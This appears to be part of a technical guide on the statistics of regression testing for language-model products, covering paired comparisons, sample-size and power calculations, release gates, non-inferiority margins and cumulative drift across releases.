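Arawjo chose Bonett–Price because of its worst-case coverage and its lower rate of false alarms. It is also about 80 times faster, though the Bayesian calculation takes only five milliseconds. Its lead over the Bayesian model in worst-case coverage is small, given that each setting had only 300 repetitions and taking the minimum over many settings selects the unluckiest result. The Bayesian model also detected more real differences, and its false alarm rate of 2.3% was still below the intended 5%.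 Some of Arawjo's settings are as artificial as negative correlations, including one where the first version passes no items and the second passes 52%. On samples from real benchmark results, both methods had average coverage between 96% and just over 98% at every size. The choice between them therefore matters little up to 100 items.

Arawjo reports that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. A likely cause is that too few of the software's random draws fit the data. In the support assistant's case, only about 80 of the 10,000 draws would have both pass rates inside their 95% intervals, and fewer still would also have a suitable correlation, so the interval's endpoints would depend on a handful of draws. If so, more draws or a better sampler would correct the problem. A team with 200 items should not use the published code with its default settings. Bonett–Price has no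 such size limit and fits in one line of a spreadsheet, so it is more practical for a pipeline.

### What breaks the pairing

An item belongs in a paired comparison only if both versions received the same input and their outputs were graded by the same rule. If an item was edited or added after the baseline run, the team can leave it out or run the old version on it. Changing the grader breaks the pairing for every item unless the new grader also regrades the old version's stored answers.

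The comparison also needs a rule for missing results. If the new version times out more often than the old one, dropping the items on which it timed out would hide that regression. *A, B, C, or Stable?* counts unscored questions as wrong, which is a sensible default when the product caused the failure. If the test server crashed, the item should run again for both versions.

Other changes leave the items matched but still spoil the comparison. The provider may have updated the model since the baseline ran, or the document collection, temperature or time limit may be different. The paired interval then measures the combined effect of the edit and the other changes, and the results can't separate them, however narrow the interval is.

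The old version would not repeat its results exactly if it were run again. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) ran Anthropic's Opus 5 twice on the same 18 problems. The totals were 9 and 8, but seven of the 18 verdicts changed. McNemar's test allows for this noise in a single comparison, but not for the reuse of one baseline run against many later versions, where an unusually high or low baseline score skews every comparison in the same direction. If W is 0.05, the score from a single run of 200 items varies around the version's long-run rate on those items with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The baseline score is also more likely to be too high than too low, because a version usually becomes the baseline after a run that passed the gate. Later versions then look slightly worse than they are.

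### When to run the old version again

The simplest remedy is to run the old version alongside the new one, on the same day and with the same settings, preferably alternating between them item by item. This doubles the number of runs, but it is worth doing before a release and whenever a hosted model, a tool or the data behind the product may have changed since the baseline run. It is also worth doing when a comparison with the stored baseline comes out close to the threshold, provided the team has decided in advance what counts as close and how it will use the second result.

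Stored results are usually good enough for routine checks of small edits. The team can run the old version five times when it becomes the baseline and store the average for each item, which reduces the standard deviation from 1.6 to 0.7 points. The items then have fractional scores, so the sign-flip test replaces McNemar's. The pipeline can also rerun the old version every week or so and compare it with the stored results to check whether conditions have drifted. A clear difference means that the baseline is out of date.

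## How many items are needed to detect a drop

The comparison of the support assistant's two versions was inconclusive. A larger suite would have narrowed the interval for the drop, and the team can calculate the size it needs before running any items.

### The formula

The number of items needed depends on the size of the true drop, the false-alarm rate and the power. Any three of these four quantities determine the fourth.

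Suppose the team will report a regression when the observed drop exceeds some cut-off. The observed drop varies around the true one with a standard error of √(V/n), where n is the number of items and V is the variance of the difference on a single item. If there is no true drop, the observed drop exceeds 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time, so a cut-off there gives a 5% false-alarm rate. If the true drop is δ, the observed drop exceeds the cut-off 80% of the time, provided that the cut-off lies 0.842 standard errors below δ. Both conditions hold when

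δ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(V/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 6.18 × V/δ²

Because δ is squared, detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many items if V stays the same. The factor 6.18 depends on the two error rates. It rises to 8.56 for 90% power, or to 7.85 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which most published formulas assume.

The first equation also implies that the minimum detectable drop, the smallest true drop that a suite detects with the stated power, is about 2.5 standard errors for a one-sided test and 2.8 for a two-sided one. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories drift when one language model takes over from another, uses the two-sided multiple to interpret a nonsignificant result. With 172 items, the study could detect a difference of about 0.033 on its scale, but the observed difference was 0.009. Detecting a true difference that small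 would take 10 to 15 times as many items, so the result is weak evidence that no difference exists.

### Three designs

A team may want to show that a version exceeds a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 85% and the true pass rate is 90%, the standard error differs between the two rates, and the formula becomes

n = [ (1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05 ]²

This test needs about 283 items, with a cut-off at an observed pass rate of 88.5%. It reverses the burden of proof, so a version is approved only if there is enough evidence that its true pass rate is above 85%. A version whose true rate is only 85% has a 5% chance of being approved, and a version at 90% still has a 20% chance of being rejected.

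When a team tests two versions on different items, V is the sum of the two variances. For a fall from 90% to 85%, V is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.2175, and the team needs about 538 items per version to detect it.

If both versions run on the same items, V depends only on the items whose results change. If 10% of all items change, 7.5% from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right, then V is 0.10 − 0.05² = 0.0975, and about 241 items are enough.

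Testing every item as a separate experiment is far more expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a framework for regression tests of agents, estimates that detecting a 10-point drop with 90% power takes about 100 runs per scenario. A suite of 50 scenarios would need 5,000 runs, which cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 each. However, for an agent with an initial pass rate of 90%, the paper's formula for comparing two versions gives about 214 runs of each. About 100 would be enough only if the team knew the old version's pass rate exactly.

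Most teams first want to know whether the average over all 50 scenarios has dropped. That takes about 214 runs per version, or four to five per scenario, which is too few to detect a 10-point drop in a single scenario.

### What a suite of a given size can detect

A team with an existing suite can calculate the suite's minimum detectable drop. The table below assumes a true pass rate of 90% for the old version, a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, 80% power, independent items, an error-free grader and one run per item and version. The last column also assumes that 2.5% of items change from fail to pass by chance and the same share from pass to fail, so rerunning an unchanged version would alter 5% of the results. A real drop adds more changes from pass to fail. All figures use the normal approximation.

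| Items | Minimum detectable drop, different items for each version | Minimum detectable drop, same items for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 points | 28 points |
| 50 | 19 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 12.8 points | 9.0 points |
| 200 | 8.6 points | 5.7 points |
| 500 | 5.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 3.6 points | 2.1 points |

If the items are related, the first column should be the effective number of items, after dividing by the design effect.

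Under these assumptions, with the support assistant's 200 items, the team would detect a five-point drop about 73% of the time, a three-point drop 45% of the time and a two-point drop 28% of the time. The team could have calculated before the test that it would probably miss a drop of three points or less.

The approximation is too optimistic for the smallest suites. An exact calculation adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of losses and gains that the chosen test would flag as a regression. With 20 items, the mid-p version of McNemar's test flags a regression only if there are at least four losses with no gains, six with one gain, or eight with two. Its power reaches 80% only at a drop of 31 points, or 36 points for the exact version of the test. With 50 items, the required drops are 15 and 17 points. For two separate sets of 20 items, Fisher's exact test, the standard exact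 test for unpaired results, needs a drop of about 38 points to reach 80% power.

When power is too complicated to calculate exactly, the team can estimate it by simulation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure. The team chooses plausible shares of losses and gains, generates thousands of artificial suites, and runs its planned statistical test on each one. The estimated power is the share of suites in which the test detects a difference in the right direction. The procedure also works for partial credit, related items or an unusual test, as long as the team can generate realistic data.

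If two models differ by two percentage points and disagree on 10% of items, a two-sided test has about 25% power with 500 items and nearly 80% with 2,000. If they disagreed on only 2.5% of items, 500 would be enough for nearly 80% power. A drop of a given size is therefore easier to detect after a small edit that changes few answers than after a switch to a new model that changes many.

Many researchers have not made this calculation. Card and colleagues estimated that WNLI, a language-understanding test with 147 items, could reliably detect only improvements of 5.3 points or more over the best model of the time. Papers that claimed improvements on it reported an average gain of 1.7 points.

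### More runs per item

The formula so far assumes one run per item. Miller gives a version for paired comparisons with several runs:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The z values are multipliers from the normal curve, 1.96 and 0.842 for the two-sided test. ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two versions' long-run pass rates. σ_A² and σ_B² are the two versions' within-item variances, and K_A and K_B are their numbers of runs.

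Miller's first example has no variation between runs and an ω² of 1/9. Detecting a three-point difference then takes 969 questions, and he concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. But the conditions he describes give an ω² of 1/12, which lowers the number from 969 to 727.

His second example has 198 questions, an ω² of 1/9 and a variance between runs of 1/6 for each model. Going from one run to ten reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Those figures match 200 questions; with 198 they are 13.3 and 7.6.) No number of runs could bring it below 6.6 points, because more runs don't reduce ω². *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the same example to point out that the extra runs improve the measurement, not the accuracy of the model or the questions.

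Repeated runs can make it much easier to detect a drop between two similar versions. Wang found that, in paired comparisons, run-to-run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In one experiment it was about six times as large, because the two models were trained from the same starting point and could solve nearly the same tasks. Averaging 36 runs would have reduced the total noise to about a quarter of its single-run level.

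Wang also gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, the difference must be about 11 points to reach the 5% level in an unpaired comparison with one run. Pairing alone or averaging over several runs alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. A true difference equal to any of these thresholds would reach significance in that comparison only half the time. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 1.4 times the threshold.

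The gain should be similar for the support assistant. If a real regression makes particular items fail every time, and the rest of the variation is run-to-run noise, running each of the 200 items five times reduces the minimum detectable drop from 5.7 to 3.8 points.

### Choosing the drop that matters

A team has to decide which drop it wants to detect based on what a drop would cost in use, because the formulas don't determine this. Suppose the support assistant handles 50,000 conversations a month, a wrong answer costs $4 in staff time, and the team usually notices a problem within two weeks of release. A one-point drop then causes 250 extra wrong answers in those two weeks, which cost $1,000. If the team is willing to risk $5,000 on a routine release, it should plan for a five-point drop. With ten times as many customers, a half-point drop would reach the same limit, and that is too small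 for a test suite of ordinary size to detect.

Some failures do more harm than others. An assistant that wrongly promises refunds in 1% of conversations may do more damage than one that gives vague answers in 5%. Averaging both into one pass rate hides the more harmful failure, so the team should give it separate items and a separate target.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they decide how much worse a treatment may be. Schmidt, Heimel and Cui (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, write that these limits are usually based on both earlier results and clinical judgement, and can be disputed. One drug trial set the limit at 20% of the standard deviation of patients' scores on a test of cognitive function. For a pass rate of 90%, the same convention would tolerate a drop of six points however harmful the failures were, so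 it is a poor substitute for an estimate of harm.

The team should decide how large a drop matters without basing that on past changes, which show only which drops are likely, or on what the suite can detect. If the team cares about a three-point drop and the suite can detect only a six-point one, the plan should include that gap. Under the table's assumptions, detecting a three-point drop would take about 540 items.

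### Estimating the variance from past results

The remaining input is V, which a pipeline that stores item-level results can estimate with little extra work. The team runs the old version twice and measures the share of items whose results change. That share plus the drop the team wants to detect is approximately the share of items whose results will change in a real comparison.

A pilot gives only a rough estimate of the share of items that change between two runs. If 10 of 200 items change, the share is 5%, with a Wilson interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. The number of items needed to detect a five-point drop then ranges from about 185 to 340. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends adding a margin to any estimate from a pilot.

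Results from development data can also help estimate how many items are needed, if the development items resemble those in the suite. Card and colleagues compared 144 models on the development and test halves of SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. Both the differences between models and their rates of agreement had a correlation of 0.99 across the two halves. The method can fail if developers have tuned the product on the development items, because the product's score on those items will be too high.

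A team with no item-level history can use Wang's rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is often close to that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n). For the support assistant, this gives 2.1 points, compared with 2.2 from the actual results. The rule comes from comparisons between different models, so it may overstate the noise between two versions of one product.

When test items come in related groups, the spread of the score needs its own estimate. Qiu tested whether earlier results can predict this spread before an evaluation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 repositories, Qiu used results from three earlier systems to predict how much the spread increases when only two repositories are used. The median error was 1%, although single predictions were off by up to about 13%.

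Qiu gives a planning example for GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems built from templates. A team has 100 problems and wants a standard deviation of at most four points. The predicted standard deviation is 2.6 points with 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.4 with 20 and 9.1 with ten, so 50 is the smallest of these numbers that meets the target. If the team has only 20 templates, raising the number of problems per template from five to ten lowers the standard deviation by just 2%.

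Qiu's pilot for this example took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation it was meant to plan. A pilot that large is worth running only if the team reuses its result. In a pipeline, the earlier evaluations serve as pilots for the next one.

### Dividing a budget

With the support assistant's figures, the team can detect a five-point drop with about 241 items run once, 179 run twice or 142 run five times. For both versions together, that is 482, 716 or 1,420 runs. As with a single score, adding new items is therefore better than repeating runs if suitable items are available, but the exact balance matters little. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if a team chose five runs per problem and new problems really cost ten times what it had assumed, its interval is only 1.3% wider than it could have been. If they cost a tenth of what it had assumed, the interval is 9% wider.

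Items don't all need the same number of runs. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes giving each item a few runs, then dividing the rest among the items in proportion to the standard deviation of each item's results. This method is known as Neyman allocation. An item that passes half the time would get five runs for every three given to an item that passes 90% of the time.

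This can work well when a few items cause most of the noise, but the first round needs enough runs per item to find them. After two runs, about half of the items that pass 50% of the time will have given the same result twice, so the method would give them no more runs. Five initial runs reduce that share to about 6%.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) also divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats, and uses the disagreement between repeated runs to decide how narrow the interval can safely be. With 1,100 outputs per model on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, its intervals were narrower on average than those from random sampling for 15 of 16 models. The median reduction was 31%. Most of the gain presumably applies to the score on a fixed set of tasks.

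If a language model grades the answers, human labels compete for the same money. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a square-root rule for dividing it. With r the judge's pass rate, and v the variance of the difference between its verdicts and the human ones,

human labels / judge-graded answers = √( v × cost of a judged answer / (r(1 − r) × cost of a label) )

In the earlier example of a judge checked against staff, v is about 0.06 and r(1 − r) is about 0.12. If a label costs 50 times as much as a judged answer, staff should label one answer for every ten that the judge grades. In the paper's experiment, labelling about 17% of the answers would have been best, but the researchers labelled only 5%. A team can check its split by comparing the labels' share of the variance with their share of the budget, which should be equal. If the share of the variance is larger, the team should buy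 more labels.

### Power after the fact

When a test finds no significant drop, someone may calculate its power from the observed drop to check whether it was high enough. This observed power adds nothing to the p-value, because either number determines the other. For the support assistant, the observed drop of four points is 1.80 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 3.6% under the normal approximation. The cut-off is 1.645 standard errors, so if the true drop were exactly four points, a repeat of the test would find a regression 56% of the time. A result exactly at the 5% level always has an observed power of about 50%.

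Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, called the practice "fundamentally flawed". Schmidt and colleagues illustrate the problem with two medical results that have the same p-value, 0.71, and the same observed power, 7%. Both are hazard ratios, which compare how often an event occurs in two groups. The first is 0.86, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.91, so the study was too small to rule out serious harm or a large benefit. The second is 1.00, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01, which rules out any difference large enough to matter. Observed power makes both studies look too small, but the intervals show that only the first was.

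Even *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (Replication Index, 2016), which defends other power calculations based on observed effects, agrees that the observed power of a single test is often uninformative. *COMMON MISTEAKS*, a University of Texas guide to statistical errors, adds that calculating power from observed effects ignores which effects would matter in practice.

A team can legitimately use the variance from a finished test to calculate the power to detect a drop whose size it chose independently of the result, roughly as *Memory Canonicalization* did. This helps to plan the next suite. To interpret the existing result, Schmidt and colleagues recommend checking whether the confidence interval includes differences large enough to matter. The support assistant's interval extends beyond eight points, so the test has not ruled out a five-point drop.

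### Getting more from fewer items

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied an agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its test suite has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. They had 574 runs from 52 days of development, and used the first half to design shorter tests and the second half to measure how closely each one reproduced the full suite's pass rate.

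They compared random subsets with three methods that use past results. Caching skips questions that almost always passed or almost always failed during the previous week and fills in the usual result. Stratified sampling sorts the questions by difficulty, divides them into equal groups and takes one question from each. Adaptive testing, a method borrowed from school examinations, uses the answers so far to choose the next question, aiming to learn as much as possible about the current version.

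| Method | Average error with 100 questions | Average error with 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 2.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Stratified subset | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Adaptive testing, one ability score | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Adaptive testing, several ability scores | 2.0 points | 1.0 points |

The stratified figures include a statistical adjustment that made little difference. Caching did worse than random sampling. When it ran 69% of the questions, its average error was 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 for a random subset of about the same size. Caching also misses some regressions, because it records another pass when a change makes the model fail a question it had always passed.

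Stratification moderately reduces the number of questions needed. A random subset would need about 260 to match the 200 stratified ones. Qiu found a gain of similar size on SWE-bench, where adjusting for difficulty reduced the standard deviation of a 40-task score from 7.1 to about 5.5 points. The benefit is probably smaller in a paired comparison, which already cancels most of the differences in difficulty.

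The company chose the stratified subsets even though the best adaptive test was more accurate. A fixed subset is simple to run in parallel and gives every version the same questions, so developers can see which results changed. The subset also worked without adjustment for five other families of agents, with an average error of 1.5 points at 200 questions. A subset designed from one day's 14 runs was about as accurate as one based on four weeks of runs. She and Lin recommend redesigning the subset after major changes and periodically running the full suite as a check.

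They acknowledge that their measures do not directly show how well a subset detects regressions or whether a release gate would reach the same decision. A subset with a small average error can still miss regressions or change the gate's decision. Under the assumptions of the table above, going from 519 questions to 200 raises the minimum detectable drop from 3.1 to 5.7 points, however well the subset represents the whole. A team with stored results can measure the loss by running its planned test on pairs of past versions, once with all the questions and once with the subset, and counting the regressions that only the full set detects.

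## Turning scores into pass/fail gates

A pipeline has to turn an uncertain score into a decision. Most gates compare the observed pass rate with a fixed threshold, such as the 85% in the support assistant's gate. Before using such a gate, a team can calculate how often it will be wrong.

### What a fixed threshold lets through

Suppose a suite has 50 items and the gate requires 90%, or at least 45 passes. The binomial distribution gives the probability that a version clears the gate at each true pass rate. The table shows these probabilities, along with those for the same gate with 20 and 200 items, which require 18 and 180 passes.

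| True pass rate | 20 items | 50 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 96% | over 99% |
| 90% | 68% | 62% | 56% |
| 85% | 40% | 22% | 3% |
| 80% | 21% | 5% | under 0.1% |

With 50 items, the gate separates a 95% version from an 80% version well, but it releases an 85% version more than one time in five. It also blocks a version at exactly 90%, which meets the requirement, 38% of the time. A larger suite would release the 85% version less often, but however many items it has, a version at exactly 90% will score below the threshold almost as often as above it. If a product's true pass rate is close to the threshold, repeated runs will keep giving different verdicts on the same product.

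Teams can avoid this by setting the threshold well below the usual pass rate. The marketing assistant that Maiorano studied succeeded about 92% to 95% of the time in early runs, and its 80% threshold was meant to leave room for normal variation. But with 133 scenarios, a version whose true rate had fallen to 85% would still pass about 94% of the time. The support assistant's gate has the same weakness, since a new version would pass about 83% of the time if the true rate fell from 90% to 87%.

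A threshold on the change in score can instead be too sensitive. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a pipeline that compares each candidate with the latest baseline on 60 samples per data set. The gate blocked a version that lacked its main safety rules and scored over 90 points lower on policy. On one data set, it also blocked a subtler variant whose routing and policy scores had fallen by one and two points, or about one sample in 60. A gate this sensitive will often block a version by chance. If 2.5% of results change from pass to fail at random, and as many from fail to pass, an unchanged version will show a net loss in about 38% of comparisons.

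### Choosing who has the burden of proof

A team can instead choose which error to limit and use a confidence interval to set the cut-off. The following gates use the same 50-item suite and 90% threshold, with one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limits. A lower-limit gate releases a version only if the lower limit is at least 90%, which requires at least 49 passes. An upper-limit gate blocks a version only if the upper limit is below 90%, which happens at 40 passes or fewer. A three-verdict gate releases at 49 or more, blocks at 40 or fewer, and treats 41 to 48 as inconclusive.

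| True pass rate | Observed-rate gate releases | Lower-limit gate releases | Upper-limit gate releases | Three-verdict gate is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | over 99% | 74% | over 99% | 26% |
| 95% | 96% | 28% | over 99% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% | 3% | 98% | 94% |
| 85% | 22% | 0.3% | 79% | 79% |
| 80% | 5% | under 0.1% | 44% | 44% |

A lower-limit gate blocks a version unless there is strong evidence that it is good enough, so the burden of proof is on the people who want to release it. An upper-limit gate puts the burden on the people who want to block the version, because it releases anything not clearly shown to be bad. For a version whose true score is exactly at the threshold, the lower-limit gate limits the chance of release to 5%, and the upper-limit gate limits the chance of blocking to 5%. With only 50 items, the opposite error rate is very high for both gates. The three-verdict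 gate limits both error rates to 5% by leaving most versions near the threshold undecided.

For a suite of fixed size, all these gates are cut-offs on the observed rate. With 200 items and a required true rate of 85%, the lower-limit gate requires at least 179 passes, or 89.5%. The team uses the interval only to set the cut-off for a chosen error rate.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a pipeline that evaluates each test condition as true, false or unknown. For example, a developer can require that fewer than 10% of predictions change, with a tolerance of one percentage point. The condition is true if the measured share is below 9%, false if it is above 11%, and unknown in between. The team has to choose in advance whether "unknown" accepts or rejects the change. If it rejects, a change passes only when the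 test shows that it meets the condition.

Their guarantees required many labelled examples. The standard formula calls for about 46,000 to measure one model's accuracy to within one percentage point with a 0.01% chance of error, although Renggli and colleagues found ways to reduce this number for common conditions. They considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds each. Two seconds may be enough to classify the emotion in a short message, which was their test case, but not to check whether an agent handled a refund correctly.

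### Three verdicts in AgentAssay

*AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj's framework for testing agents, calculates the two-sided 95% Wilson interval for the pass rate over repeated runs of a scenario. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise.

The paper's example has an observed rate of 90% and a threshold of 85%. Recomputed, the intervals are:

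| Runs | 95% Wilson interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

The pass at 200 runs would have been inconclusive with 179 successes instead of 180. With 200 runs, an agent with a true rate of exactly 90% passes only about 56% of the time. The support assistant's old version, with 180 of 200, would just pass under this rule. The new version's result is inconclusive because its interval includes 85%, although it passes the company's own gate.

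For everyday pipelines, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per scenario, with a sequential test that can stop earlier. At 30 runs, the three-verdict rule with an 85% threshold passes only a perfect score. With a 90% threshold, it can never give a pass, because the lower confidence limit for 30 out of 30 is 88.6%.

An inconclusive result goes to manual review. The pipeline can instead treat it as a warning and let the release go ahead unless somebody intervenes. The three-verdict gate then works as an upper-limit gate, which shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to block the release.

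### When "no significant drop" counts as a pass

Bhardwaj uses a different rule to compare a new version with its baseline. The team first sets the smallest drop that matters, say 10 points. The new version fails if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least 10 points. It passes if the drop is not significant and the test had enough planned power, say 90%. Any other result is inconclusive.

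The condition for a fail gives the test less power than stated in the paper's theorem. With a baseline of 90% and 214 runs of each version, a test for significance alone would detect a true 10-point drop 90% of the time. But a fail also requires an observed drop of at least 10 points, and when the true drop is exactly 10, the observed drop is smaller about half the time. So only about 50% of these bad versions fail. About 10% pass and go out automatically, and about 40% are inconclusive, so a reviewer has to catch them.

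*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a non-significant result is not evidence that there is no difference. Requiring high power makes it safer to pass a new version on such a result, since a version that is 10 points worse then passes only 10% of the time. But with more runs, this rule can withhold a pass even though the evidence for release is stronger. Suppose the observed rates are 90% for the old version and 86% for the new one. With 214 runs of each, the p-value is 0.10, so the new version passes. With 1,000 runs of each and the same rates, the p-value is 0.003, so the result is inconclusive. Yet the larger test gives better grounds for release, because the upper limit for the drop is 6.4 points instead of 9.2, which is further below the 10 points that matter.

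Drug regulators faced the same problem decades ago, when they needed evidence that the body absorbs a generic drug about as well as the original. Their standard method was to accept the drug if the difference was not significant and the estimated power was at least 80%. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, gives an example in which differences of up to 20 units are acceptable. Under this method, a drug with an observed difference of 10 units passes if the standard error is 6 but fails if it is 2.

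Schuirmann also calculated how often this method accepts a drug exactly at the edge of the acceptable range. The maximum is 6% in a trial with 12 subjects and 9.6% in one with about 42, and it approaches 20% as trials get larger. The alternative is to require that the confidence interval for the difference lie entirely inside the acceptable range. That method was better for nearly all purposes, and with it, more precise data never count against a drug.

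### Non-inferiority and the margin

A release gate usually needs only one side of this test, called a non-inferiority test, because an improvement of any size is welcome. The team sets a margin, the largest drop it will tolerate. The null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and the version passes only if the upper confidence limit for the drop is below the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends such a test when the new model has other advantages, such as lower cost, and only needs to avoid being meaningfully worse.

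The support assistant lost 14 items and gained six, a drop of four points with a standard error of 2.2 in the paired comparison. The one-sided 95% upper limit is

4 + 1.645 × 2.22 = 7.65 points

The new version fails the non-inferiority test with a margin of five points, but it passes the 85% gate and the exact McNemar test does not show a regression. These results are consistent because the data are too weak either to show a regression or to rule out a drop of more than five points. With 20 changed items, the team could have ruled out such a drop only if the new version had lost at most 11 of them.

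A good version needs enough items to pass such a test. The formula for sample size still applies, with the distance between the true drop and the margin in place of the drop:

n = 6.18 × V / (margin − true drop)²

If 10% of results change between versions, the test needs about 250 items to give an equally good version an 80% chance of meeting a five-point margin. It needs about 680 to give the same chance to a version that is truly two points worse, even though the team's rule allows a two-point drop.

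Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) compare three release rules in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. One uses only the observed drop, one allows release unless the data show harm, and one requires non-inferiority. In their simulation, a new model had to stay within two points of its predecessor in each of 32 categories, with 512 examples per category. The new model was 2.2 points worse in one category and better in the rest. The observed-drop rule allowed its release 41% of the time, the rule that blocks only when the data show harm 99.7%, and the non-inferiority rule 2.6%.

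The excess drop was only 0.2 points, so the harm was nearly impossible to detect. But the rule that tests for harm also does badly when the harm is large and the suite is small. In another of their examples, the true drop is 20 points, the margin is five, and the standard error is 10, which is typical of a paired test with about 20 items. The rule that tests for harm releases this model 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority rule.

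Checking several categories separately also affects the two rules differently. A team that tests for harm in 32 categories has to make each test stricter to limit false alarms, which makes harm harder to detect. A non-inferiority gate that requires every category to pass needs no such correction, because a bad category has at most a 5% chance of passing, regardless of the results in the others. However, this gate fails good versions more often as categories are added. If a good version has a 90% chance of passing in each of five independent categories, it will pass all five only 59% of the time.

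A team has to choose the margin, the largest drop in score it will tolerate, before it sees the results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a human review. The paper used a margin of two points, which was also the smallest difference its paired comparisons could detect, but a test suite's inability to detect small drops doesn't justify a larger margin.

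*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressed versions of a model still write correct code. Its margin was three points on 542 tasks, or about 16 tasks. That is less than the smallest gain from moving from a three-billion-parameter model to a seven-billion one, 5.2 points. The paper reports that its verdicts stay the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. However, a different test, corrected for the number of model sizes, gave p-values of 0.051, less than 0.001 and 0.051 for three of the sizes, so two of them narrowly missed the 5% level. A team should therefore choose both the test and the margin in advance.

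### Setting the thresholds

If customers need at least 85% of answers to be acceptable, the threshold is 85%, regardless of how the previous version scored. If the team only wants to keep the quality it has, it compares the new version with the baseline, and the margin is the largest drop it would accept. A release can depend on both checks.

Severe failures need their own rule. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) sets a target of 100% over repeated trials of each scenario for rules about safety and about when an agent must decline to act, and 95% for ordinary quality. If the grader cannot reach a verdict, the trial counts as a failure under the safety rules. Under the quality rules, Song excludes the trial from the pass rate and reports it separately. This exclusion inflates the pass rate if the grader fails to reach a verdict mainly on bad answers.

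*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) also sets separate requirements for each kind of risk. In its example, a coding assistant needs a pass rate above 95% for database code, perfect formatting of structured data and no security violations. In a trial with 25 prompts, database and login code stayed stable when the model changed, but structured data often broke. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition, and that strict thresholds may raise too many false alarms while lenient ones may miss serious regressions.

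Small categories make such thresholds misleading. In a category of eight prompts, "above 95%" requires all eight to pass. With 20 safety items, a 95% threshold allows one failure, and a product that really fails 8% of such items will pass the gate about half the time. Before adopting a threshold, a team should calculate how many failures it allows in each category and how often a product with a given failure rate would pass.

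The team also has to decide in advance what happens after an inconclusive result. Zhang and colleagues keep the old version, which is the safest choice if it still works and nothing urgent depends on the change. More runs or new items can help if the result is close and the team has planned for them. Otherwise a person should decide, using more than the score. For the support assistant, that person should read the 14 lost items. If most of them involve wrong refund amounts, the developer should fix the prompt first, but if the grader rejected most of them for harmless changes in wording, the grader needs fixing.

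### Small losses add up

A margin limits the loss in one release, but losses can add up over many. If each new version only has to be within five points of the one before, ten releases can each lose two points and still pass, which lowers the true pass rate from 90% to 70%.

A version that is worse by less than the margin is more likely to pass with a larger test suite. If 10% of results change between versions, a version that is two points worse passes a gate with a five-point margin 38% of the time with 200 items, 68% with 500 and over 99% with 2,000. The test is working correctly, since the margin allows a two-point loss.

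Medical statisticians call gradual deterioration over a series of approved updates bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied how a regulator might approve updates automatically. One simple policy compares each update with the currently approved version, and another compares it with the first approved version. In their simulations, bio-creep was common under simple policies that did not control errors over the whole series of updates.

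Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, analyse the same problem for systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts. They prove that if the rule allows each category to fall by a set tolerance from the current version, the losses can add up over many updates. If the rule uses the starting version as the reference instead, no category can fall below its starting level by more than the tolerance plus twice the estimation error, however many updates there are. With the support assistant's five-point margin, three two-point losses would total six points and exceed the limit, so the third version would have at most about a 5% chance of passing.

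They also simulated 300 decisions per run, with a tolerance of five points and edits that often helped one category but hurt another. Some category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 20% to 58% of runs when the reference was the current version, but in under 1% when it was the starting version.

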